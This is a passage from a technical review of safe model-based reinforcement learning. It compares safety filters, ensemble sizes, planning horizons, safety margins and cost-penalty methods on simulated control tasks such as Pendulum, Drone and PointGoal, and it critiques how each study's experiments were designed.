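The predicted variances cover only randomness in the environment, so uncertainty due to missing data appears as a gap between the tubes. The safety argument depends on the real trajectory staying inside a tube or between tubes. A state between the tubes is still safe because the limits form a convex region, in which any point between two allowed points is also allowed. But if all the networks are wrong in the same direction, the real state can lie outside all the tubes and beyond the limits.

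The filter is not given the full safe set in advance either. It begins with the region of starting states and adds states from which it has found a plan, after a delay of several training epochs. The delay is meant to prevent model exploitation.

### Four tasks

Gronauer and colleagues tested X-MPSC on four simulated tasks:

| Task | State variables | What the limits restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | Angle and speed |
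| Cart Pole | 4 | Cart position and pole angle |
| Two-Link Arm | 8 | Position of the arm's tip |
| Drone | 12 | Tilt of the body |

For each task, a safe but low-performing controller first collected 8,000 steps of data. The policy then learned with Janner and colleagues' method, using the same five networks as the filter. The comparison included five other safe reinforcement learning algorithms, including TRPO-Lagrangian, with five random seeds each.

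Without a physical prior, X-MPSC had far fewer violations in training than the other algorithms on most tasks. On Drone, one competitor performed about as well. TRPO-Lagrangian earned somewhat more reward. These counts are totals over training, and each violation ended the episode. An agent that fails early therefore starts more episodes in the same number of steps and has more chances to fail, which can widen the differences between algorithms.

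In a second version, Gronauer and colleagues added prior knowledge in the form of equations of motion whose parameters were off by 20%, so the networks only had to learn a correction. Violations fell by about a factor of ten, with none on Pendulum and nearly none on Drone, and there was no loss of reward. Cart Pole remained difficult because the pole starts in an unstable position and the agent soon reaches states where the controller cannot yet stabilise the pole.

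These comparisons measure the whole method. To examine individual settings, Gronauer and colleagues varied four of them on Pendulum and ran all 54 combinations, with five trials each.

| Setting | Values | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble size | 1, 3 or 5 networks | Larger ensembles had fewer violations |
| Planning horizon | 5, 7 or 9 steps | Longer horizons led to faster learning but more violations |
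| Delay before the safe set grows | 5, 10 or 20 epochs | Longer delays led to fewer violations but less reward |
| Physical prior | With or without | The prior cut violations by about a factor of ten |

The average for each ensemble size covers 90 runs, with the other three settings balanced, so these settings cannot explain the difference. But the averages don't show how the settings interact, such as whether ensemble size still mattered once the networks had the prior. The study also covers only the simplest of the four tasks.

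### Why an inaccurate prior helped

The effect of the prior is the best evidence here that a better model reduces violations, because the filter, ensemble sizes and horizons were the same with and without the prior. Gronauer and colleagues attribute the improvement to more accurate predicted trajectories. However, they report no prediction error for either version, so it is unknown how much accuracy improved or over how many steps the gain lasted.

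Their explanation is plausible given the pendulum's initial data. A random controller collected the data and never swung the pendulum above the horizontal, so the networks had to extrapolate to the upper half of the circle. The prior contains the correct form of the gravity term, (g/l)·sin φ, where g is gravitational acceleration, l is the pendulum's length and φ is its angle from upright. If the assumed length were 20% too great, the prior would underestimate this term by 17% at every angle. A network without the prior could be wrong by much more at angles missing from its training data.

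A test on held-out data from the lower half could easily miss this benefit. Multi-step training on the same recordings would not produce this benefit, because it reweights errors on the recorded states and adds no information about the upper half. The result therefore supports improving the model in the states the agent will visit, but provides little evidence about the loss horizon. Because the planning horizons were only five to nine steps, it also provides little evidence about accuracy over long rollouts.

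The prior may have helped in other ways. Because all the networks share it, they probably disagree less in unfamiliar states, so the filter finds acceptable plans more often and uses its fallback less. The policy also earned substantially more reward on Pendulum with the prior, so the agent visited different states and collected different data. Measuring the rollout error on the plans the filter accepted, with and without the prior, would help separate these effects.

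### More networks make the filter stricter

A larger ensemble can reduce violations even if no network becomes more accurate, because any one network can reject a plan. Suppose each network wrongly accepts 20% of unsafe plans and wrongly rejects 5% of safe ones, and their errors are independent.

| Networks | Unsafe plans accepted | Safe plans rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 14% |
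| 5 | 0.03% | 23% |

In this example, a single network would have to make 25 times fewer mistakes on unsafe plans to match three networks. Real networks are trained on shared data and tend to make the same mistakes, so the true benefit is smaller. Comparisons of model accuracy still need ensembles of equal size here too, because the stricter rule alone could explain a fall in violations.

Using ensembles of equal size does not remove the problem completely, because training can also change how much the networks disagree. If a multi-step loss brings their predictions closer together, the filter will accept more plans. This is harmless if the networks agree because they are right, but dangerous if they now share an error.

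Rejecting safe plans can create risk, because the agent then has to rely on an older plan. Gronauer and colleagues observed that one failure to find a plan could lead to a series of them. Planning also takes longer with a larger ensemble. In their timing test, finding a plan took 0.09 seconds with one network and 0.87 seconds with five.

Another way to use the ensemble is to restrict where the filter may plan. Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, combine five networks into a single prediction and allow plans only where the networks mostly agree. For each state variable, they calculate

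noise variance / (noise variance + variance due to disagreement)

and require the average over the variables to be at least 0.9, or 0.7 on Cart Pole. With a single variable and a threshold of 0.9, the variance due to disagreement can be at most a ninth of the noise variance.

Their filter, UPSi, had fewer violations in training than X-MPSC on Pendulum, Cart Pole and Drone, with similar returns. Both filters used five networks, so ensemble size cannot explain the difference. UPSi intervened more often and also found a plan more often, despite its longer horizons:

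| Task | Steps without a plan, UPSi | Steps without a plan, X-MPSC | UPSi horizon | Longest horizon tried for X-MPSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.04% | 0.56% | 10 | 9 |
| Cart Pole | 0.75% | 7.15% | 15 | 7 |
| Drone | 0.42% | 0.65% | 9 | 5 |

The comparison may favour UPSi. Frauenknecht and colleagues tuned UPSi for their tasks but ran X-MPSC with the settings that Gronauer and colleagues had found best for slightly different tasks. In the new version of Cart Pole, for instance, the pole could tilt by 24° instead of 12°, and the cart had to move to a new position. The tested version of UPSi also omits parts of the design that its formal guarantee depends on.

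### What a longer horizon changes

If a filter requires every plan to end in a safe set, a longer horizon lets the agent move further from that set. A short horizon makes the filter restrictive but not unsafe. Suppose a car can brake at 1 m/s² and the safe set consists of all states in which it stands still. If the plan has to end there within one second, the filter can allow speeds of up to 1 m/s. With two seconds, it can allow up to 2 m/s.

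Longer horizons on Pendulum led to both faster learning and more violations. This may be because an agent with nine steps to return to the safe set can explore more widely than one with five, so it learns faster but also reaches states that the networks predict less well. Prediction errors also accumulate over more steps. Gronauer and colleagues did not measure either effect, so their results cannot show which one caused the additional violations.

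A longer horizon can also make a filter more cautious, because its margins grow with each step of the plan. With Wabersich and Zeilinger's pendulum settings, the limits shrink by 2% after one predicted step and by 20% after ten. At the end of the 20-step plan, the bounds of the safe set shrink by 38%.

A controller can be designed so that its safety does not depend on the choice of horizon. *Conflict-Predictive Variable Horizons in Multi-Drone Distributed Model Predictive Control* (2026) uses predicted conflicts between drones to choose a horizon from a fixed range. The safety proof covers every horizon in that range, so it holds however poor the predictions are. If the predictor never predicts a conflict, the drones pass closer to each other, but the guarantee still holds under the paper's assumptions.

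The number of steps over which a filter minimises its corrections is a separate setting. The standard filter minimises only the next correction, so it may repeatedly let the agent approach a limit and then push it back sharply. In *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023) minimise corrections over several future steps, using a nominal model to predict what the policy will propose. On a real drone, using ten steps instead of one reduced the oscillation near the limit from 16.3 cm to 3.6 cm. The experiment measured smoothness rather than violations, but they warn that rapid corrections can cause violations if the model's error bounds do not hold for them.

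### A safety critic at four horizons

A filter can also look ahead without rolling out a dynamics model. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) train a safety critic, a network that estimates whether a robot will get through the next H steps without a failure that ends the episode. It learns from recorded trajectories in which each step is labelled by whether such a failure followed within H steps. The filter averages the lowest 40% of the predictions from five critics and adjusts the proposed action if the predicted safety would fall too far. Unlike in X-MPSC, a single pessimistic network cannot block an action, and disagreement between the critics slightly loosens the constraint.

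Ju and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot on flat ground, then tested it on flat and uneven ground with random pushes or noise in its actions. They compared filter horizons of 1, 10, 25 and 50 steps, with five seeds each, and measured success rate and return, not the number of constraint violations. The 25-step horizon (half a second) was the most consistent, with the best or nearly the best success rate across a wide range of disturbances. The filter often reacted too late with a one-step horizon, while a 50-step horizon tended to make it too cautious, which lowered returns and sometimes success rates. The appendix lists H = 5 among the main settings, but this comparison doesn't include it, so it is unclear which horizon was used for the paper's other results.

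The main version of the critic does not chain predictions, so compounding model error cannot explain why 50 steps did worse. Ju and colleagues suggest that longer horizons are harder to learn and that the critic overfits to the training conditions. But even a perfect critic would be more cautious at a longer horizon. If a robot has a 1% chance of falling at each step, its chance of staying upright is 78% over 25 steps and 61% over 50. A filter that intervenes when this chance is below 70% would act only at the longer horizon.

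An earlier warning can still be worth some false alarms. Ju and colleagues compared their critic with SafeFall, an existing fall predictor. On flat ground with pushes, the critic warned of failures an average of 30 steps ahead, compared with 12 for SafeFall. The critic also raised more false alarms (7.4% against 1.6%), but robots that used it succeeded more often under pushes, especially on uneven ground. The reported accuracy of about 62% for both predictors is inconsistent with their much lower error rates, so these percentages are uncertain.

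A second version of the filter uses a dynamics model, the standard simulator, to predict the next state before the critic scores it. On uneven ground with strong pushes, this model no longer matched the robot's real behaviour. In one episode, the predicted safety score dropped to about 0.5 while the score of the actual next state stayed close to 1, and the filter made needless corrections. Ju and colleagues note that the opposite error could hide a real danger. Overall, the version without the model was more successful under pushes, but the version with the model did better when action noise was frequent.

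## Planning on PointGoal: violations the model had foreseen

A safety filter needs a fallback for steps where it finds no safe plan. The planners in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, a November 2026 study by Samuel Younger, have no fallback and carry out the least bad plan. Younger recorded whether each plan had passed a safety test inside the model, so the study can separate violations that followed a failed test from those that followed a passed one.

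### Data, model and safety test

The tasks are two levels of the Goal task from Ji and colleagues' benchmark. PointGoal1 has eight hazard circles in a 3 m square. PointGoal2 has ten hazards and ten vases in a 4 m square, and touching a vase is also a violation. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps but ends at the first violation. The violation rate is therefore the share of episodes that end in a violation, not a count of unsafe steps, and the return includes only the reward collected before any violation.

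The training data come from Liu, Guo and colleagues' *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They trained policies with safe reinforcement learning algorithms under various cost limits, then thinned out trajectories with similar total reward and cost. Younger cut every trajectory at its first violation, which left 0.88 million of about 2 million transitions for PointGoal1 and 1.15 million of 3.4 million for PointGoal2. Of PointGoal2's 3,442 trajectories, 329 had no violation. The other 3,113 each end in a violation, so violations make up 0.27% of the remaining transitions.

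The model encodes the robot's sensor readings as 32 numbers and predicts how they change with each action. For a planning horizon of N steps, Younger used multi-step training on windows of N + 1 transitions, so the loss horizon is 11 when N is 10.

A second network estimates the distance d to the nearest violation from the predicted state. Its training gives up to five times more weight to samples close to a hazard. The planner subtracts a safety margin ε from this distance and requires, at every step k of the plan,

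d(k+1) − ε ≥ 0.95 · ( d(k) − ε ).

This condition, a form of control barrier function, limits how fast the robot may approach a hazard. With a margin of 0.2 m, a robot 0.6 m from a hazard is 0.4 m outside the margin and may close at most 5% of that distance, or 2 cm, in one step. A plan that moves it to 0.55 m in one step fails, although the robot would still be far from contact. If the robot is already inside the margin, a plan passes only if every step moves it outwards until it has left.

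### Four planners, one model

Successive convex programming improves a single plan. It replaces the model with a linear approximation around that plan, solves the resulting convex problem to get a better plan, and repeats up to 40 times. The result depends on the starting plan. The plain version starts from the previous step's plan, shifted by one action. The combined version also runs a small sampling search and starts from the better of the two plans.

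The other two planners, the cross-entropy method and MPPI (model predictive path integral control), use only sampling. MPPI gives better-scoring samples more weight. Each planner draws 65,536 action sequences in each of six rounds, 128 times as many as the combined planner's search, so that planning takes about as long. Both rank sequences that fail the safety test below those that pass. If none passes, they prefer sequences with the smallest total shortfall.

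The main comparison used one model per task and four margins from 0.1 to 0.5 m. Every planner ran on the same 30 layouts in each setting, for a total of 240 episodes per planner.

| Planner | Episodes with a violation | Difference from the combined planner (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Combined | 21% | – |
| MPPI | 25% | 3.8 points (−1.5 to 9.0) |
| Cross-entropy method | 25% | 3.3 points (−1.7 to 8.4) |
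| Plain convex programming | 58% | 36.7 points (28.8 to 43.8) |

The combined planner's lead over the samplers could be due to chance. It also disappears in a larger set of six models, three per task, which differ in how sharply their outputs are allowed to change with their inputs. Across these models, the combined planner's violation rate was 0.1 points below MPPI's and 0.7 points above the cross-entropy method's. Plain convex programming, however, was the least safe planner on all six.

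All four planners used the same models, so the models' error on held-out data cannot explain the 37-point gap. Search error, as defined in *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, accounts for at least 63% of the plain version's violations, and the model and its safety test made a violation unavoidable in at most 21% of episodes. These bounds are approximate because the definition assumes that planners use equal computation, but the combined planner uses extra computation for its sampled start.

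More sampling did not make the agent safer. On PointGoal1, increasing the number of sequences per round from 512 to 65,536 left MPPI's violation rate almost unchanged (23% and 24%) and raised the cross-entropy method's rate from 18% to 26%. Model exploitation could explain this rise, but with 120 episodes per rate, so could chance.

### Warned and unwarned violations

For margins of 0.1 m or more, between 93% and 98% of each planner's violations came within ten steps of a plan that had failed the safety test. For the combined planner, about 3% of the plans that failed were followed by a violation within ten steps, compared with 0.04% of the plans that passed. In 720 episodes, it had 12 violations with no failed plan in the preceding ten steps, and the sampling planners had between 5 and 13.

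In the unwarned cases, the agent relied on plans that looked safe but were not. A more accurate model could prevent these violations directly, but they make up at most 7% of any planner's total. It could prevent the others only by changing what the agent did earlier or by helping the planner find a safe plan after the warning.

The figure of 93–98% is weaker evidence of foresight than it looks, because a plan can fail the test without the model predicting contact. The robot must cross the margin to reach a hazard, and inside the margin any plan that does not lead outwards at once fails. Some warnings may therefore reflect only how close the robot already was. Frequent failures would also precede many violations by coincidence. If plans failed at random on 12% of steps, 72% of ten-step periods would contain at least one failure.

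The two per-step rates are better evidence. A violation was about 75 times as likely after a failed plan as after one that passed, so the learned distance function carries information about danger. But about 97% of failed plans were not followed by a violation within ten steps.

The split also leaves out planning without a margin, where violations that come with no warning may be much more common. On PointGoal1 with no margin, the combined planner found a plan on 97% of steps that met the safety test and that small changes could not improve. Yet 17 of its 30 episodes ended in a violation. Younger does not report how many of these came without warning.

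### Whether prediction error came first

If an agent carries out a plan that failed the test, the immediate problem seems to be in the planning. In their survey of world-model safety, Wang and colleagues also classify an accurate warning that a planner does not act on as a planning failure. But they add that a correct warning can come too late for a backup plan to work, and that assigning blame requires finding the first error rather than the last.

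An earlier misprediction could have led the robot into a state from which it could not avoid a violation, like the infeasible states that PROCO is designed to identify. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) call such states irrecoverable in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*.

Such an error can be mistaken for a planning failure, as in this constructed example. A robot drives straight at a hazard at 1 m/s. It can brake at 1 m/s², so it needs 0.5 m to stop, but its model assumes 1.25 m/s² and predicts 0.4 m. The planner uses no margin and starts to brake 0.45 m from the hazard's edge, when a violation is already unavoidable. Because the robot brakes less than predicted, the predicted stopping point moves toward the hazard, and 0.2 m from the edge the model predicts that the robot will enter it. If that is within ten steps of the violation, the violation counts as warned, although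 the model's error caused it.

With a margin of 0.1 m, equal to the model's error in the stopping distance, the planner would have had to brake at 0.5 m, just in time. This is why, as argued earlier, the margin should be as large as the error. It also means that a warning is useful only if the robot can still act on it. The published counts show whether a failed plan occurred in the last ten steps before a violation, but not how early the first one occurred or whether a safe plan still existed then.

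Replaying the runs could settle this, because the random seed fixes the layout, the starting state and the planner's random numbers. A researcher could repeat each run up to the first failed plan before the violation, then search for a safe plan in the real simulator. If the search finds one, either the planner missed it or the model wrongly predicted that it was unsafe, and scoring the plan in the model would show which. If no safe plan exists, the researcher would need to go back to the last state where the robot could still have escaped. A plan that passed the test there but led into danger would suggest model error or too short a planning horizon.

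The study shows that few violations came directly from plans that looked safe, at least with a margin, but without such a replay it does not show whether better predictions would have changed the others.

### When a larger margin backfires

Younger also varied the margin while keeping each model fixed. On PointGoal1, with 30 episodes per setting, the combined planner's violations fell from 17 (57%) with no margin to two (7%) with a margin of 0.5 m. The return peaked at 1.9 with a margin of 0.1 m and fell to 0.6 at 0.5 m.

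On PointGoal2, the rate fell from 37% with no margin to 13% with margins of 0.1 and 0.2 m, then rose to 43% at 0.5 m, where the average return was negative. The sampling planners followed the same pattern on both tasks.

One likely reason is crowding. With a 0.5 m margin, the zones that the planner must avoid have a combined area 2.2 times that of the whole square on PointGoal2 and 1.4 times on PointGoal1, counting overlaps more than once. With no margin, the combined planner's optimisation ended without a plan that met the test on 0% of steps on PointGoal2 and 1% on PointGoal1. With the largest margin, these shares rose to 26% and 12%. When every available plan fails the test, the planner minimises the total shortfall, which has no separate term for actual contact.

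Only one of the six models showed the steady improvement on PointGoal1. On the other five, including the other two for PointGoal1, the combined planner had its lowest violation rate at a margin of 0.1 or 0.2 m, so the number of obstacles cannot be the whole explanation. A margin can compensate for model error only if the planner can still find a route.

### Horizons of 20 and 30 steps

On PointGoal1 with a margin of 0.2 m, every planner had fewer violations at planning horizons of 20 and 30 steps than at 10. Too few violations remained at the longer horizons to compare the planners' safety. At both, the combined planner differed from each sampler by a net of one episode in 30.

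A longer planning horizon could explain the improvement. The study does not require plans to end in a safe set, so a ten-step plan can pass the test while the robot is still heading for a hazard. Thomas and colleagues show that a planner with a perfect model can avoid irrecoverable states if it looks ahead at least as many steps as can pass between entering such a state and violating a constraint.

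But each horizon had its own model, trained on windows of 11, 21 or 31 transitions, so better long-range predictions could also explain the improvement. The weighting of the steps changed too, so the average prediction counted in the loss was about 5 steps ahead at the shortest horizon, 9 at the middle one and 15 at the longest. The networks for distance, reward and value trained on the same windows. Each model came from a single training run, so the improvement could also be random variation between runs.

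The study reports no rollout error for any model, so it is unclear whether the longer windows improved accuracy. It does compare predicted with real returns, and the overestimate grew slightly, from about 2.1 at a horizon of 10 to about 2.5 at 30.

Other experiments have varied the two factors separately, but they measured task performance, not violations. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) trained one model on 5-step rollouts and another on 20-step rollouts, then used each with three planning horizons. On four tasks with doors and drawers, each model ranked an expert's actions against 100 random alternatives for a target 20 steps away. The table shows the average share of random alternatives ranked above the expert's actions, so lower is better.

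| Training rollout | Planning horizon 5 | Planning horizon 10 | Planning horizon 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 33% | 16% | 0% |
| 20 steps | 37% | 16% | 0% |

Here the planning horizon accounted for nearly all of the difference, and longer training rollouts for almost none. The same was true when the model controlled the robot. With the model trained on 5 steps, success on eight tasks rose from 17% to 37% when the planning horizon increased from 5 to 20 steps and the number of candidates stayed the same. Training length did matter for very short rollouts. For the same type of model, five-step training doubled the distance at which the ranking was reliable, compared with one-step training.

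These results may not carry over to hazards. *HaM-World* (2026) varied the planning horizon of fixed models on four control tasks and found the highest returns at 6 to 14 steps. At 20 steps, returns on three tasks were 9% to 86% lower than at the original horizon of six. Zhao and colleagues' success rates on TwoRoom, by contrast, changed sharply with the training rollout. In PROCO, longer rollouts raised costs on the navigation tasks, although PROCO used them to train the policy, not to plan.

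### The crossed experiment

To separate the two explanations on PointGoal, each model would have to plan at each horizon. Younger ran only the three combinations on the diagonal:

| Training window | Planning horizon 10 | Planning horizon 20 | Planning horizon 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 transitions | Tested | Missing | Missing |
| 21 transitions | Missing | Tested | Missing |
| 31 transitions | Missing | Missing | Tested |

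The missing six need no new training, because a model that predicts one step at a time can produce a rollout of any length. The planning horizon is the cause if violations fall from left to right within a row, since the model stays the same, and training is the cause if they fall from top to bottom within a column. The two could also interact. For example, longer windows might help only when planning 30 steps ahead.

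A firm answer would require several training runs per window, all with the same step weighting. Otherwise, chance differences between networks could look like an effect of the window. To link an effect of training to accuracy, the experiment would also have to measure each model's rollout error on held-out data and on the plans the agent carries out.

A follow-up study would also need about 200 independent episodes per combination, compared with 30 in the original study, to detect a fall in the violation rate from 20% to 10% with 80% power. At the longest horizon, the combined planner takes 3.6 seconds per step, or an hour for a full episode. The cross-entropy method with 512 sequences would be more practical, since it took only 0.03 seconds per step at a horizon of 10 and was about as safe at that horizon.

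## Fewer violations with the dynamics model left unchanged

On PointGoal1, a wider safety margin reduced violations without any change to the model. Other methods also keep the same model design and training loss but change how the agent uses the model's predictions, by penalizing uncertainty, shortening rollouts, or combining cost estimates more cautiously.

However, most of these agents refit the model as they act, using the data they collect. A safer policy visits different states, so its model trains on different data and ends up with different weights, even when the model design is the same.

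### Adding uncertainty to the predicted cost

Ma and colleagues call their method the conservative and adaptive penalty (CAP). Its derivation starts from the gap between a policy's real cost and its cost in the model. Imagine running the policy in the model for j steps and in the real environment after that. Moving the switch one step later changes the expected cost only because the model, not the environment, now produces the next state. Adding up these changes gives

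real cost − predicted cost = Σ γ^(j+1) · E[ V(real next state) − V(model's next state) ], summed over j = 0, 1, 2, …

Here γ is the discount factor, V(s) is the real expected future cost from state s, and E averages over the states and actions that the policy reaches in the model. Suppose the expected difference in V after taking action a in state s is never more than β·u(s, a), where u measures the model's uncertainty and β reflects how much V can vary. The planner can then replace the cost c(s, a) with

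c(s, a) + γ·β·u(s, a).

Any policy that keeps this inflated cost within the budget in the model also keeps its real cost within the budget.

The penalty can be very large. If costs lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, V can range from 0 to 100. A model that puts 1% of the probability on the wrong next states may then need a penalty of 0.99 per step, almost the full cost of an unsafe step.

For environments with few states, Ma and colleagues derive u from the number of times n that the agent has tried an action in a state:

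u = √( |S| / (8n) · ln( 4·|S|·|A| / δ ) ),

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and δ is the allowed probability of failure. Their test environment is an 8×8 grid with four actions, and the agent collects 15,000 samples in all. That is 59 samples per state and action on average. With δ at 5%, u is still 1.16 at the end of training, although the total variation distance it is meant to bound can't exceed 1. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that such a penalty may leave no acceptable policy. In practice they use κ/√n, with an adjustable scale κ.

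After each episode, CAP compares the real cost with the budget and updates the scale:

κ ← max{ 0, κ + α·(real cost − budget) }.

An episode over budget raises κ, and one under budget lowers it. If the budget is zero, κ can never fall, because costs are never negative.

Across 100 random gridworlds, an average of 10.2 of the 30 policies produced during training broke the cost limit when there was no penalty. With κ fixed at 0.1, the average was 0.7, and with the adaptive penalty, no policy broke the limit in any gridworld. Feedback alone could not have prevented the first violation. CAP avoided it by starting with a high κ and halving it only until some policy met the inflated limit.

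### How much the adaptive scale contributes

The larger tests used HalfCheetah, with a speed limit, and Car-Racing, where the agent sees images and the car must never skid. On HalfCheetah, u is the largest standard deviation predicted by any of five networks, and on Car-Racing it is the disagreement among several networks. The violations below are training episodes over the limit.

| Penalty scale κ | HalfCheetah return | HalfCheetah violations (of 100) | Car-Racing return | Car-Racing violations (of 200) |
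|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,588 | 80 | 26.9 | 184 |
| 0.1 | 1,774 | 70 | 35.4 | 149 |
| 1 | 1,093 | 0 | 6.2 | 30 |
| 10 | −37 | 0 | 1.0 | 52 |
| Adaptive | 1,456 | 1.7 | 21.7 | 93 |

The penalty made a large difference on both tasks, but adapting its scale mainly increased return. A fixed scale of 1 led to fewer violations and lower return than the adaptive scale on both tasks. However, someone choosing a fixed scale wouldn't know in advance that 1 is a good value and 0.1 is not.

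The model differed between penalty scales because CAP refits the networks after every episode, and an agent without a penalty runs faster, so its model learns from faster movement. Ma and colleagues do not report prediction error for the different scales. Different training data are unlikely to explain most of the fall from 80 violations to none, since the penalty directly lowers the speed that the planner will accept. Planning with one frozen model at several values of κ would show how much of the fall is due to the penalty alone.

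### A penalty that outweighs any reward

Thomas and colleagues put safety into the reward instead of a separate budget. Their method, safe model-based policy optimisation (SMBPO), treats an unsafe state as one that the agent can never leave and that gives a reward of −C at every step. C must be large enough that no reward collected on the way to a violation can make up for the penalty.

The difficulty is the irrecoverable states, from which a violation is unavoidable but has not yet happened. Suppose the violation always follows within H* steps. The agent can then collect the highest reward, r_max, for at most H* steps before the penalties begin. A safe agent receives at least the lowest reward, r_min, at every step. The safe choice has the higher discounted total if

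C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H* − r_max.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, C must exceed 0.11 if H* is 10, 1.7 if it is 100, and 151 if it is 500. C must grow with H* because discounting reduces the weight of a penalty for a distant violation. The model's rollouts should also be at least H* steps long, or the agent must learn about later violations through its value estimates. H* is usually unknown. Thomas and colleagues used ten-step rollouts, which worked slightly better than five-step ones.

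Their safety proof for learned models assumes that the model's set of predicted next states always includes the real one, and that each action is scored by the worst state in that set. The experiments do not test this guarantee, because they averaged over the networks instead of using the worst case, which was too cautious and hindered exploration.

The tasks required three simulated robots not to fall and a fourth, the cheetah, not to touch the ground with its head. SMBPO matched or exceeded the returns of four model-free safe algorithms with far fewer total violations. It also had fewer violations than Janner and colleagues' method, which is the same algorithm with C set to zero. Thomas and colleagues show these counts as curves averaged over five runs and give no totals. When they set C by hand, larger values substantially reduced violations but slowed learning.

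The comparison with C = 0 changes only one number in the algorithm, so it is much better controlled than the comparison with model-free methods. But each agent refits its networks every 250 steps on its own data. An agent that falls less often spends more time upright, so its model may become more accurate in upright states.

### Ending rollouts when the networks disagree

Constrained model-based policy optimisation (CMBPO), by Zanger and colleagues, controls how far the agent relies on its model. At each step of a rollout, it measures disagreement within an ensemble as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between its members' predictions. The rollout ends once the accumulated disagreement reaches a limit. If the limit is 1, a rollout through familiar states with a disagreement of 0.05 per step ends after 20 steps, and one through unfamiliar states with 0.5 per step ends after two.

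CMBPO also mixes real transitions into the training data to cap the networks' average disagreement. If their average disagreement on synthetic data rises to twice the cap, synthetic data can make up at most half of the mix.

Zanger and colleagues compared this rule with two schedules that lengthened all rollouts over 1,000 rounds of training, from 3 to 15 steps and from 5 to 25. They ran each version four times on two tasks with a simulated four-legged robot. The robot had to keep away from walls in one task and run in a circle without leaving a corridor in the other. The adaptive version met the cost limit more consistently and reached higher returns. The agent's value estimates often deteriorated under the schedules, sometimes permanently. The benefit of adapting the share of real data was less clear.

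The paper's explanation is that short rollouts contain less model error but make the agent rely more on its value estimates, so no single length suits every state. The adaptive rule may also have changed the average rollout length, which can affect safety by itself, as the PROCO experiments showed. All versions used the same network design, but each agent retrained its model on its own experience.

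CMBPO also incurred much less cost in training than model-free algorithms before it found a compliant policy with a given return:

| Task | CMBPO | Best of three model-free algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Robot among walls | 18,000 | 385,000 |
| Cheetah behind a moving obstacle | 58,000 | 100,000 |
| Robot on a circular track | 107,000 | 1,548,000 |

The reduction in violations comes from learning with far fewer real steps. During training, CMBPO kept to the cost limit slightly less consistently than the model-free algorithms. It also performed poorly in preliminary tests on Safety Gym, which Zanger and colleagues attribute to hidden parts of the state and strong correlations between state variables.

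### Costs beyond the end of the rollout

Stopping a rollout early also leaves later costs out of the total, so comparing that total with the budget for a whole episode makes the agent look safer than it is. *Model-based Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via a Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithm* (Jayant and Bhatnagar, 2022) corrects for this by multiplying the budget by a factor β below 1 (unrelated to the β in CAP's derivation). The algorithm gives cost more weight relative to reward whenever the predicted cost of the short rollouts exceeds the reduced budget.

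The obvious choice for β is the rollout length divided by the episode length. In Jayant and Bhatnagar's PointGoal experiment, this ratio was 0.1, which reduces an episode budget of 18 to 1.8 per rollout. They found that this still led to violations, which they attribute to errors in the model. Another possible cause is that the rollouts begin at the start of an episode. If the robot usually starts clear of hazards, the first tenth of an episode contains less than a tenth of its cost. Smaller values of β lowered the real cost, but very small ones also lowered the return.

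The main tests used PointGoal and CarGoal with 15 hazards instead of 10, and eight runs per algorithm. The method reached about the same return as PPO-Lagrangian, its model-free counterpart, with a third to a quarter of the real steps and about 60% fewer hazard violations over the whole of training. These figures imply that it entered hazards 1.2 to 1.6 times as often per step as PPO-Lagrangian, so it had fewer violations only because it finished learning sooner.

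This comparison can't hold the dynamics model fixed, since PPO-Lagrangian has none. The tests with different values of β come closer to doing so, but the agent still retrains its ensemble on new data. Jayant and Bhatnagar point out that cautious exploration gives the model a narrower range of data, even when the number of samples is the same. They found this most noticeable with the four-legged Doggo robot.

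The algorithm also does not check cost when deciding whether to keep training the policy in the current model. It continues as long as the predicted return improves in enough of the networks, then collects new data. An update that raises both return and cost can therefore pass the check.

### How SPOWL combines cost estimates

Latyshev and colleagues tested ways to combine the estimates of several cost networks in SPOWL, their agent for Safety-Gymnasium. Each network estimates the future cost of an action and learns from a target, which is the cost of the current step plus the discounted estimate for the next state. With five networks, the target can use their lowest, highest or average estimate.

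For rewards, SPOWL uses the lower of two estimates, a common protection against overestimating the return. The same rule is dangerous for costs because it underestimates them. If five estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, the lowest is on average 1.16σ below the true value. The bias at each state also carries over to the state before it. With γ = 0.99 and new errors of the same size at every state, the estimate ten steps back is about 11σ too low.

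The experiments supported this reasoning. Using the average estimate worked best. Using the lowest led to dangerous numbers of violations, and using the highest overestimated the costs and produced worse policies. In a separate test, Latyshev and colleagues varied how they combined the estimates when updating the policy. The highest estimate was generally safer than the average in that test, but on PointGoal2 and PointPush1 it lowered the return without reducing cost.

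SPOWL also replaces its planner's fixed limit on predicted cost, because low limits stopped the agent from exploring and higher ones sharply increased violations. Applying the limit to only the plan's three steps did not solve this, since allowing about one unsafe step per plan could allow about 70 in a 200-step episode. SPOWL instead compares each plan with the average for actions proposed by the current policy, and accepts it only if its predicted cost is no higher and its predicted return is no lower. This limit is lenient while the policy is unsafe, which lets the agent explore early on but also lets the planner accept plans with high predicted cost. The limit becomes stricter as the policy improves.

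SPOWL's dynamics model is even less fixed than those of the earlier methods. One loss trains the encoder, dynamics and cost networks together, so changing how the cost estimates are combined changes the training targets for all three. This changes the latent states and predictions even before the agent collects different data.

### A world model trained once

The video model in *SafeDojo* is much closer to being fixed. It learns from 1,500 simulated robot-arm trajectories per group of tasks, half of them with collisions. The policy then trains entirely inside this model and collects no further data in the simulator, so a safer policy can't change the model, although it still visits different imagined states.

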